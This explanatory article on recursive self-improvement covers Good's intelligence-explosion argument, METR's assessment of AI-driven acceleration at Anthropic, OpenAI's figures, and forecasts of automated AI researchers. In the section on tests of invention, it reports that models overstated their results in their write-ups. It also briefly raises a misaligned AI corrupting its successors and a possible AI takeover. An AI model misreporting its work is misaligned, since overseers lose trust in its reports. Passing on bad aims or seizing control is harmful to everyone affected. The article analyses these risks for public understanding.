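# Recursive self-improvement timelines, and whether the case for safety concern depends on scaling

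## What recursive self-improvement and scaling mean

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems design and build better AI systems, which then do the same. The idea dates from the 1960s, but for decades it remained a topic for philosophers and futurists because no machine could do any real part of an AI researcher's job. Machines now do much of that job. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code going into Anthropic's codebase as of May 2026. But writing code is only one part of research, and much of the disagreement over recursive self-improvement comes from treating one part of research as if it were all of it.

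### Good's argument

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far outdoes any human at every intellectual activity, and concluded that it would set off an "intelligence explosion". In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) spelled out a step that Good had left unstated. With that step included, the argument is as follows.

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
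2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine is better at it than any human.
3. Humans designed the machine. Since it can improve on the best design that humans can produce, it can improve on its own.
4. Its successor is a better designer still, and can produce a better machine again.
5. If every machine in the series does what it is able to do, the series climbs far beyond human intelligence.

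Good wrongly expected the machine by 2000, but the weak point in his reasoning is step 4. A better designer can produce a better machine, but the argument doesn't establish how much better. Suppose the first machine scores 100 and its successor scores 110. If every later gain is also at least 10 points, the scores have no ceiling. If each gain is half the one before, the scores run 110, 115, 117.5 and never reach 120, even though every machine is better than its maker. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make this objection in economic terms, arguing that an explosion need not follow if new ideas get harder to find or the loop runs short of something it needs. Good's argument therefore doesn't support his claim that the explosion would "unquestionably" come.

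Chalmers added that the conclusion holds only "absent defeaters", such as a war that destroys the means of building machines or a decision not to build them. He also distinguished an explosion in intelligence from an explosion in speed, either of which could in principle happen without the other. If machines design faster chips and run on them, a design cycle of two years may shrink to one year, then six months, then three, and the infinite series of cycles would fit within four years.

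### Four meanings of one phrase

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" now covers much more than Good's argument. A researchers' note from METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes the confusion. Some writers use the phrase for any feedback from AI into AI development, others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others for development that AI carries out with full autonomy. The researchers decided not to use it as a technical term. Others still use it, so it helps to ask which of four things a speaker means.

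The mildest form of recursive self-improvement is AI that helps researchers. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term broadly enough to include this. One of his examples is a 2022 project that used AI to find a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the operation that takes up most of a neural network's computing time. AI did improve the means of making AI here, but people chose the problem, built the search system and decided what to do with the result, so AI was not doing most of the research.

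In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, AI did most of the research under human direction. The company asked a group of Claude agents (models that act in a loop, with tools) to work on an open question in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using roughly $18,000 of computing. They proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, but humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. This was also a single, well-defined project, far from building a new model. AI's share was much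 lower across the company's whole research and development. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported the company's own figure of 26% in September.

Full recursive self-improvement means that an AI system designs and trains its successor without human help. Anthropic's essay reserves the term for this case and adds that "we are not there yet". Even full recursive self-improvement would not guarantee acceleration, and progress could even slow. If all the researchers left a company, its AI systems might still produce a better model but need five years to do what they and the researchers had done together in one. The researcher Ajeya Cotra uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines can just barely keep a sector going without people, one of some forty rival terms listed in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026).

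The last meaning is a loop that keeps accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues call it self-sustaining acceleration and define it as AI speeding up AI progress with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute (computing power, counted in operations for a training run or in chips for a company's stock). It depends on how strongly a gain in today's models raises the rate at which the next ones improve. That feedback could pass the critical strength before full automation, while humans still choose the research directions. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the threshold as a property of the whole system of people, machines and experiments, rather than a particular level of machine intelligence. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the feedback is still too weak, though it seems to be growing.

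Writers also disagree about what "self" means. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, points out that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the phrase, used it in 2008 to mean a single AI rewriting the algorithm it runs on. Present practice looks more like many copies of one model helping to train a different model. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "self" in a purely structural sense, meaning that the process builds on its own products, whatever the individual machines are. This looser reading is more useful here because it describes what companies are trying to do. But an AI that trains a new model faces much the same difficulty as its human developers did in giving the new model the right goals, whereas an AI that edits itself might keep the goals it has.

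Self-improving systems also differ in who checks the improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers on such systems. In nearly all of them, the system improves against a fixed outside standard, such as a test suite or a proof checker, while humans audit the outcome. Very few describe a closed loop, in which the system generates, validates and applies its own changes. Chen and colleagues consider a closed loop most consequential when the system also rewrites its own definition of "better". They could see only what companies publish, so their count may miss the most advanced work.

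### How developers make a current model

Today's leading AI systems are large language models. Each is a neural network, a mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers begin by collecting and cleaning large amounts of text and other data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats this work as a separate stage of development.

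The next stage is pretraining, in which the network reads text and guesses each next word or piece of a word. A training program compares each guess with the actual text and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answer more likely next time. The average error is called the "loss", and a lower loss means better prediction. Scaling pretraining means using a larger network, more data and more compute. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after this stage. Pretraining is still producing gains. OpenAI, the maker of the GPT models, recently published loss figures for 13 of its models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to them and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a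 year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. In mathematics and code, a program can often check the answers. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes a cycle in which the model writes its way to an answer, a program checks it, and the next round of training makes the successful kind of writing more common. Salvaggio, a sceptic, notes that skill at tasks with checkable answers need not bring the other skills that research requires. Scaling adds more tasks and more attempts at each.

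Comparing models with nearly the same pretraining loss shows how much this stage contributes. The figures come from Kaplan's article, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary. The scores are on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

| Model | Developer | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | nearly equal to 3.7 | 130 |
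| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | nearly equal to 3.5 | 140 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Reinforcement learning is not the only cause of gaps like this one, because o1 and o3 also reason at length before they answer.

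The third place compute goes is that reasoning, which happens when the model is used. A finished model can write out long chains of thought, try several solutions, check them, or work as an agent for hours. None of this changes the weights, and each new question requires more compute. Chen and colleagues cite work by Snell and others in which extra compute for revision and search at the time of use improved results more than using the same compute for a larger model. Anyone who claims that "scaling has stalled" therefore needs to say which kind of scaling they mean, because bigger pretraining runs could stop paying off while reinforcement learning and longer reasoning continued to improve the models.

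### More compute and better algorithms

Progress can come from more compute or from algorithmic progress, which means better methods that reach the same capability with less compute or a higher capability with the same amount. A simple measure of algorithmic progress, from Cunningham and colleagues, is how much training compute a developer needs to match the prediction quality of GPT-2, a model from 2019. That requirement fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of roughly two and a half each year.

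Recursive self-improvement and scaling are separate in principle. If chip supplies stopped growing, AI systems doing research could still look for better methods, and those methods would make them more effective researchers. A sustained acceleration on a fixed stock of chips is called a "software intelligence explosion". In practice, the benefit of a better method can depend on scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A design called mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each input, might save only about 10% of the compute in a small training run but give a fourfold gain in a run 100,000 times larger. Some of the progress that seems to come from better methods would then depend on larger training runs, and would stop if runs stopped growing. Davidson guesses that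 the effect is small, given how companies probably measure their progress, and asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

### How soon, how fast and how dangerous

Discussions of recursive self-improvement often conflate when it will happen, how fast it will go and how dangerous it will be. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), for example, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 above 60%. That forecast is about the date, and it leaves open how long the successor would take to arrive and how much better it would be. Any combination is possible. Full automation could come soon and lead to modest, steady gains, or it could come late, when there are far more chips for automated researchers to run on, and then progress very quickly.

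Whether recursive self-improvement is dangerous is a separate question from how fast it happens, although speed affects the danger. Ord lists several ways in which faster progress could do harm. It could push capabilities ahead of safety research and of society's ability to respond, and it could widen the leader's margin over rivals until the winner takes everything. A single AI with bad aims could also corrupt every system that came after it. That last danger doesn't require an intelligence explosion, since a fault can also pass through a slow series of successors. Some dangers don't require recursive self-improvement at all. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in important systems within weeks, and such a tool would matter a great deal even if no better model ever followed it. But rapid progress might go well if the systems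 driving it were trustworthy. Good attached a similar condition, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", which Gizmodo quotes but most retellings omit.

A prediction that today's methods will stop short of full recursive self-improvement doesn't by itself show that concern about AI is premature, because the prediction is about the date, or perhaps the speed, rather than the danger. We first need to settle how much of the concern would remain if scaling did stop short.

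### Release, internal deployment and oversight

A release makes a model available to people outside the company, through a product, a paid API, or a download of the weights. Internal deployment is a company's use of a model for its own work, often before a release and sometimes without one. One chart in Anthropic's essay has two marks for Mythos Preview, one for internal access and a later one for its launch. The gap matters because recursive self-improvement would take place inside the company, where a model can speed up work on its successor before the public has access to it.

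Oversight means the testing, monitoring and review of AI systems by people inside or outside the company who have the power to act on what they find. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes that companies report how well they oversee their AI agents' actions, how much of the research AI does, and how they use their compute. It also promises to embed outside evaluators at the company. Outside reviews can be thorough but late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November and dealt with the models of 15 July, sixteen weeks earlier. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from those models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public could not check much of the reasoning. In the companion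 study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Many proposals for slowing AI down would space out public releases so that testers can keep up. Longer intervals would give outsiders more time with each public model, but they might also mean bigger jumps between models and more months in which only the company's staff can see what the newest one does. The second question is whether the pace of oversight depends more on the pace of releases or on who gets access to a model, and when, while the company is still using it only internally.

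## How soon AI might build its own successors

No AI system has yet designed and trained its successor alone, so forecasts of when one will are based on how much of AI research is already done by AI and how fast that share is growing. AI companies hold most of the evidence. During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published some of their internal figures, and METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying whether AI was speeding up the work. AI very probably is speeding it up, though the size of the effect is uncertain, and AI has done far worse in outside tests that required it to invent something.

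### Anthropic's internal figures

Before February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. In May 2026 it wrote more than 80%. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. In a July note on researcher productivity at Anthropic, METR (2026) suggested some reasons for the overstatement. AI may write wordier code than people do, much of the extra code may be low-stakes work that nobody would have bothered with before, and some researchers may be producing code because they enjoy it.

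Line counts also don't measure who directs the work. Anthropic built an index to measure this, and the 26% figure that Campbell reported comes from it. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude graded the result on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Leading roughly means doing most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. The share of work that Claude led rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. In August, Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work and fully autonomous in none of it. The share it led could jump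 like this even if its ability climbed steadily, because many tasks can cross the cut-off for leading at about the same time.

Claude is strongest when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the program run faster while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about a 52-fold one in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. These figures depend on how much the starting code can be improved, so real training runs did not become 52 times faster, but the comparison between models is fair.

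Research taste, the judgement about which problems and experiments are worth pursuing, is much harder to score. Anthropic tried to measure it using real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 moments at which the researcher had taken a detour. For each one, Claude models saw only the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. A separate Claude that knew how the session had turned out then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

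That doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic had picked moments at which the researcher went wrong. It ran the same test on 127 moments at which the researcher's next move was already strong, partly to check that the judge didn't just favour other models. The models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time in that test. If every research decision resembled one set or the other, researchers would have to go wrong on about two decisions in three for a model with scores of 64% and 20% to win half the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, because the models were tested on the same moments, but the difference is only about 17 decisions.

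Staff members' estimates of their own speed are weaker evidence. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks the company to publish the wording of the question and how long people spent answering it. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that an earlier staff survey in the report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and framing.

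### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports how often the company's agents finish the research tasks that staff give them. In October, agents working without help completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Staff presumably hand over the tasks they expect agents to manage, so the 46% is not the share of OpenAI's research that agents could do alone. A four-hour task is also much shorter than building a new model.

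OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites an earlier OpenAI figure for the heaviest tenth of users, whose daily use of coding agents rose from around $1,000 at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. But these figures measure how much AI people use, not what they get from it.

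### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR measured Anthropic's models to find out whether all this activity produces better models sooner. It used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that the team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but never asked to try those models itself.

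Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. METR is unsure how far the gains extend to open-ended work.

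The main public evidence is Anthropic's benchmark index, the AECI. Since October 2025, scores have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate. METR gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa notes that this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions, such as about how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed, give estimates from 1.1 (almost no acceleration) to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well.

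The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast. Scores on many of the benchmarks are close to the maximum. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with public models on METR's own tests.

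Unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change in pace. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview, with the same pace before and after it. The newer internal models make that reading much harder to defend and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The distinction matters because a steeper trend might continue, while a single jump would give little reason to expect another.

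METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This may be its most important finding, because bigger training runs would have been the obvious explanation, and a speed-up from them would have had little to do with AI doing research. But training compute could still have kept growing at its old rate, in which case the past year can't show how fast Anthropic would have progressed on a fixed stock of chips.

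Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Readers can't check this because Anthropic removed METR's details of bottlenecks from the public version, along with key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers go faster. METR said readers had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

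In the redacted public version of its August risk report, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at "not yet" a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible, though Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. METR's outside check had limits. Anthropic dropped a planned review of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. One METR team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

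Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. The public figures don't quite establish this, because METR compared the past year with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. If progress was slow in that period, doubling its rate could still fall short of twice the fastest sustained rate.

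### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI contributed.

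New training methods can also speed up progress without AI doing most of the research. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that capabilities began improving faster around the arrival of reasoning models, when developers started using much more reinforcement learning and letting models think for longer. Three of its four measures showed the change. The fourth, based on a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, did not. The gains from new training methods can therefore be uneven, with the largest on the kinds of task that developers train for.

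The strongest challenge to the 80% figure concerns experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had good reason to buy them more compute for testing their ideas. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle this, because a company can run many more small experiments without making its main training runs grow any faster. Tadepalli uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

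software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If labour and compute rise in proportion, compute accounts for 45% of the gain and labour for 55%. AI labour's share of the acceleration is then 55% of METR's 80%, or about 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half. Tadepalli infers the extra compute from the company's incentives, so Anthropic could settle much of the question by publishing how much it spends on experiments. Even if Tadepalli is right, AI would still have caused a large part of the acceleration, and the company would have bought the extra compute because of AI.

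### Tests of invention

AI can double a research team's speed without contributing any important ideas. People supply the ideas, and AI writes the code, runs the experiments and reports the results. METR found a similar pattern at Anthropic, where AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life". Full recursive self-improvement requires AI to supply the important ideas too, and two outside tests suggest that the models of mid-2026 could not.

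Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human-developed one they had not seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They had already been exposed to the human method, so their results don't show whether they would have invented it.

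Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. One training method and two research questions are a small sample, and developers have released stronger models since. Still, these failures are more relevant to full automation than any count of merged code, because the agents had to decide what was worth trying and whether it had worked.

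Patel expects this weakness to matter less than it seems because of AI's progress in mathematics. AI struggled with school competitions in 2024, but in 2026 it took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar reward. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or finding new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved the prize problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, whereas an AI company mainly wants a training recipe that works, and persistent trial and error can find one.

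One weakness in the comparison is that a computer can check a proof with little computation, whereas checking a training recipe means training models, and a recipe that helps a small model may not help a large one. Epoch AI's task was also a fair example of the search for training recipes that Patel has in mind, and the models did badly at it. Anthropic argues more modestly that most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, so AI without good research taste could still keep research accelerating. That is plausible and fits METR's findings, but it is an argument for faster research with people still in charge and doesn't show that AI could do the research without them.

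### The forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecast more than most after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that the report implies a 1.7-fold acceleration from AI alone, about five months ahead of their scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their statistical model had put the chance of that much acceleration by November below 4%.

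They forecast two events. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) exists roughly when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually every task and could automate all white-collar work. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, instead interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and the researcher Ege Erdil about an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gives odds for an SAR and complains that people use the word "timelines" for everything from a new capability to human extinction.

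| Date made | Forecaster | Event | Probability or date |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Jack Clark, Anthropic | A model fully trains its successor by the end of 2028 | Above 60% |
| August 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | SAR before 2029 | 50% |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | An automated AI researcher by March 2028 | A company goal, with no probability |
| 10 November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | SAR during 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown | "Likely", according to all the authors |
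| 10 November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI before 2028 | 35–65% |
| 13 November 2026 | Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030, possibly in 2027 |
| 18 November 2026 | Mowshowitz | SAR during 2027 | Somewhat under 50% |
| 27 November 2026 | Ege Erdil | An intelligence explosion producing AI that surpasses any human expert before 2029 | About 20% |
| 27 November 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo | The same explosion before 2029 | Above 50% |
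| 27 November 2026 | Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

These numbers refer to different events, so they can differ even where the forecasters agree. Clark's event requires only a successor, however modest, whereas an SAR has to beat the best human team. But a company with an SAR might still keep its human researchers and never let a model train its successor alone. TED-AI goes far beyond AI research, so someone could expect an SAR in 2027 and TED-AI several years later. OpenAI's date is a target, and a company can have reasons to announce an ambitious one. OpenAI said in September that it had reached its earlier goal of an "automated research intern", which is an easier job than doing research unsupervised. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz discusses, considers another event, a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months.

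Some of the disagreement is real, because Erdil and Kokotajlo estimated the probability of the same explosion by the same date, and Kokotajlo's estimate is more than twice Erdil's 20%. Even 20% is high for an event of this size, and both agreed that society needs a plan for it. Erdil's 20% is consistent with a median of 2040 for full automation, since Erdil takes an early explosion seriously but thinks a much slower course is more likely.

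Lifland and colleagues used several methods to reach their new forecast. Extending the recent trend in AI's research taste gives an SAR in July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty in the trend. Extending Anthropic's automation index gives late 2027, and extending staff reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. They also took their old statistical model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI had already sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. The median SAR date in those futures was February 2027, but adding an estimate of the speed-up in May made it later.

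The agreement among these methods is only limited reassurance, because several of them extend roughly a year of data from one company. If Anthropic's past year was unusual, those methods will all be wrong. The filtered model had also given a probability of under 4% to what METR found, so the futures that pass the filter come from the edge of its range and may be odd in other ways. The forecasters looked for the reason their model had failed but came to no strong conclusion. Mowshowitz thinks that some people are overreacting, and that METR's report should not have surprised them so much, because the companies had been describing this pace for months.

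### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra argues that a doubling of progress is much more significant than it sounds, and that simply extrapolating from it leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra spends most of the argument inferring from the doubling how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working.

1. A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods, so the growth rates of the two add up. If each used to supply half of the growth, and training compute still grows at its old rate, better methods must now arrive three times as fast to double the total. If methods used to supply two-thirds, they must arrive 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's part in it.
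2. Finding better methods takes both research labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that output grows with the square root of labour when compute does not change. Researchers then need 4 times as much labour to double their output, and 9 times as much to triple it.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and each new idea takes more work than the last. After several months at the higher pace, Cotra estimates that the necessary labour has risen to about 10 times what people would supply alone.
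4. Better models make researchers more productive still, which brings even better models sooner. If this keeps compounding, progress soon becomes extremely fast.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff reported a similar speed-up of their own, about 12-fold, but they voted with emoji and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The 10-fold estimate also depends heavily on the formula in step 2. With Tadepalli's labour exponent of 0.55, the range of 4 to 9 falls to roughly 3.5 to 7.4. If Anthropic also expanded its compute for experiments, researchers needed less of a boost from AI.

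The argument depends mostly on step 4, as a simple calculation shows. Anthropic has just made about two years' worth of progress, measured at its old pace, in one year. Suppose the next two years' worth takes six months, the following two years' worth takes three months, and so on, halving each time. Anthropic would then make ten more years' worth of progress in just under a year. If each two years' worth instead takes only 10% less time than the last, the same progress takes about three years and eight months. We can't tell from METR's figures which case is closer to the truth, because one faster year shows only the new pace, not how it will change.

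Step 3 is also a reason for caution about step 4. If ideas keep getting harder to find, researchers will need more and more help from AI just to maintain today's pace. Whether AI improvements also speed up progress depends on the returns to research effort. The extrapolation also assumes that METR is right about the size and cause of the acceleration, that the gains aren't confined to tasks with clear answers, and that no other part of the work becomes a bottleneck, as human code review already has at Anthropic. Cotra presents the one-year result as a naive extrapolation, and it is better evidence that such a short timeline is possible than that it is likely.

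### Which forecasts depend on current methods

Cotra's extrapolation and those of the AI Futures Project extend trends in large language models trained in roughly today's way. They depend on these models continuing to gain research ability, including research taste, but not on training compute growing faster than before. Patel's forecast also depends on such gains, since it assumes that the training that worked so well on checkable mathematics will work on AI research. OpenAI's target is so close that it leaves little time to find and develop a replacement for current methods.

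Clark's forecast is harder to classify because it doesn't specify how the model that trains its successor will work. But Clark also co-wrote Anthropic's essay, which calls it "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods could give AI the judgement to choose its own research problems. The essay describes a future where more compute and data never produce that judgement, and further progress has to wait for a new idea, such as a replacement for the transformer, the network design behind all the leading models. Anthropic considers this unlikely because none of the abilities it measures has stopped improving. Its best measure of research judgement is the next-step test, where the models still usually did worse than a researcher who was on the right track.

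Erdil's later median forecast of 2040 leaves more room for such a delay, with more than a decade to find new methods. Mowshowitz warns against any plan that works only if the crucial events happen in 2027. If research taste stopped improving, an SAR and a model that trains its successor on its own would both probably arrive later than most of these forecasters expect. The acceleration METR measured could still continue, since it began while people were choosing the research directions.

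## Whether the self-improvement loop needs ever more compute

A software intelligence explosion requires progress to keep accelerating even if a company gets no more chips. We can't determine from METR's measurements of Anthropic whether that would happen there. It depends on how much extra research each improvement in AI makes possible and how much more research the next improvement takes.

### How one improvement pays for the next

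Suppose a company has automated all of its AI research and has a fixed stock of chips. Some chips run the AI researchers, some run their experiments, and the rest train new models.

1. The AI researchers find a better method, such as a way to get the same answers from half the computation.
2. The company builds the method into its models. The same chips can now run twice as many AI researchers, or a similar number of better ones.
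3. This stronger workforce looks for the next improvement, which is harder to find because the easy ones have gone.
4. If the workforce has grown by more than the difficulty has, the next improvement arrives sooner than the last one did. Otherwise it arrives later.

The AI workforce could be very large from the start. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person a working day. That works out to the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues allow for the figure being about ten times too high or too low. They assume that an expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's models. Even their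 low figure of 2 million is far more than the thousands of researchers the leading companies employ.

But a company can replace its human researchers with AI only once. A huge new workforce would speed up progress, though progress could still slow down afterwards as ideas became harder to find.

### The threshold

Economists describe steps 3 and 4 with a single number, the returns to research effort, or r. It is the number of times software doubles in effectiveness when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 2, doubling cumulative effort makes software four times as effective. The equation is S = E^r, where S is the effectiveness of software and E is cumulative effort.

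To double S, a company has to multiply E by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. Under full automation the workforce doubles whenever S does, so the company also supplies effort twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. At r = 1 the two effects cancel and progress continues at a steady pace. At r = 0.8 each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the last, and the tenth takes almost five times as long as the first. At r = 1.2 the ratio is 0.89, and at r = 1.9 it is 0.72, which makes the tenth doubling about twenty times quicker than the first.

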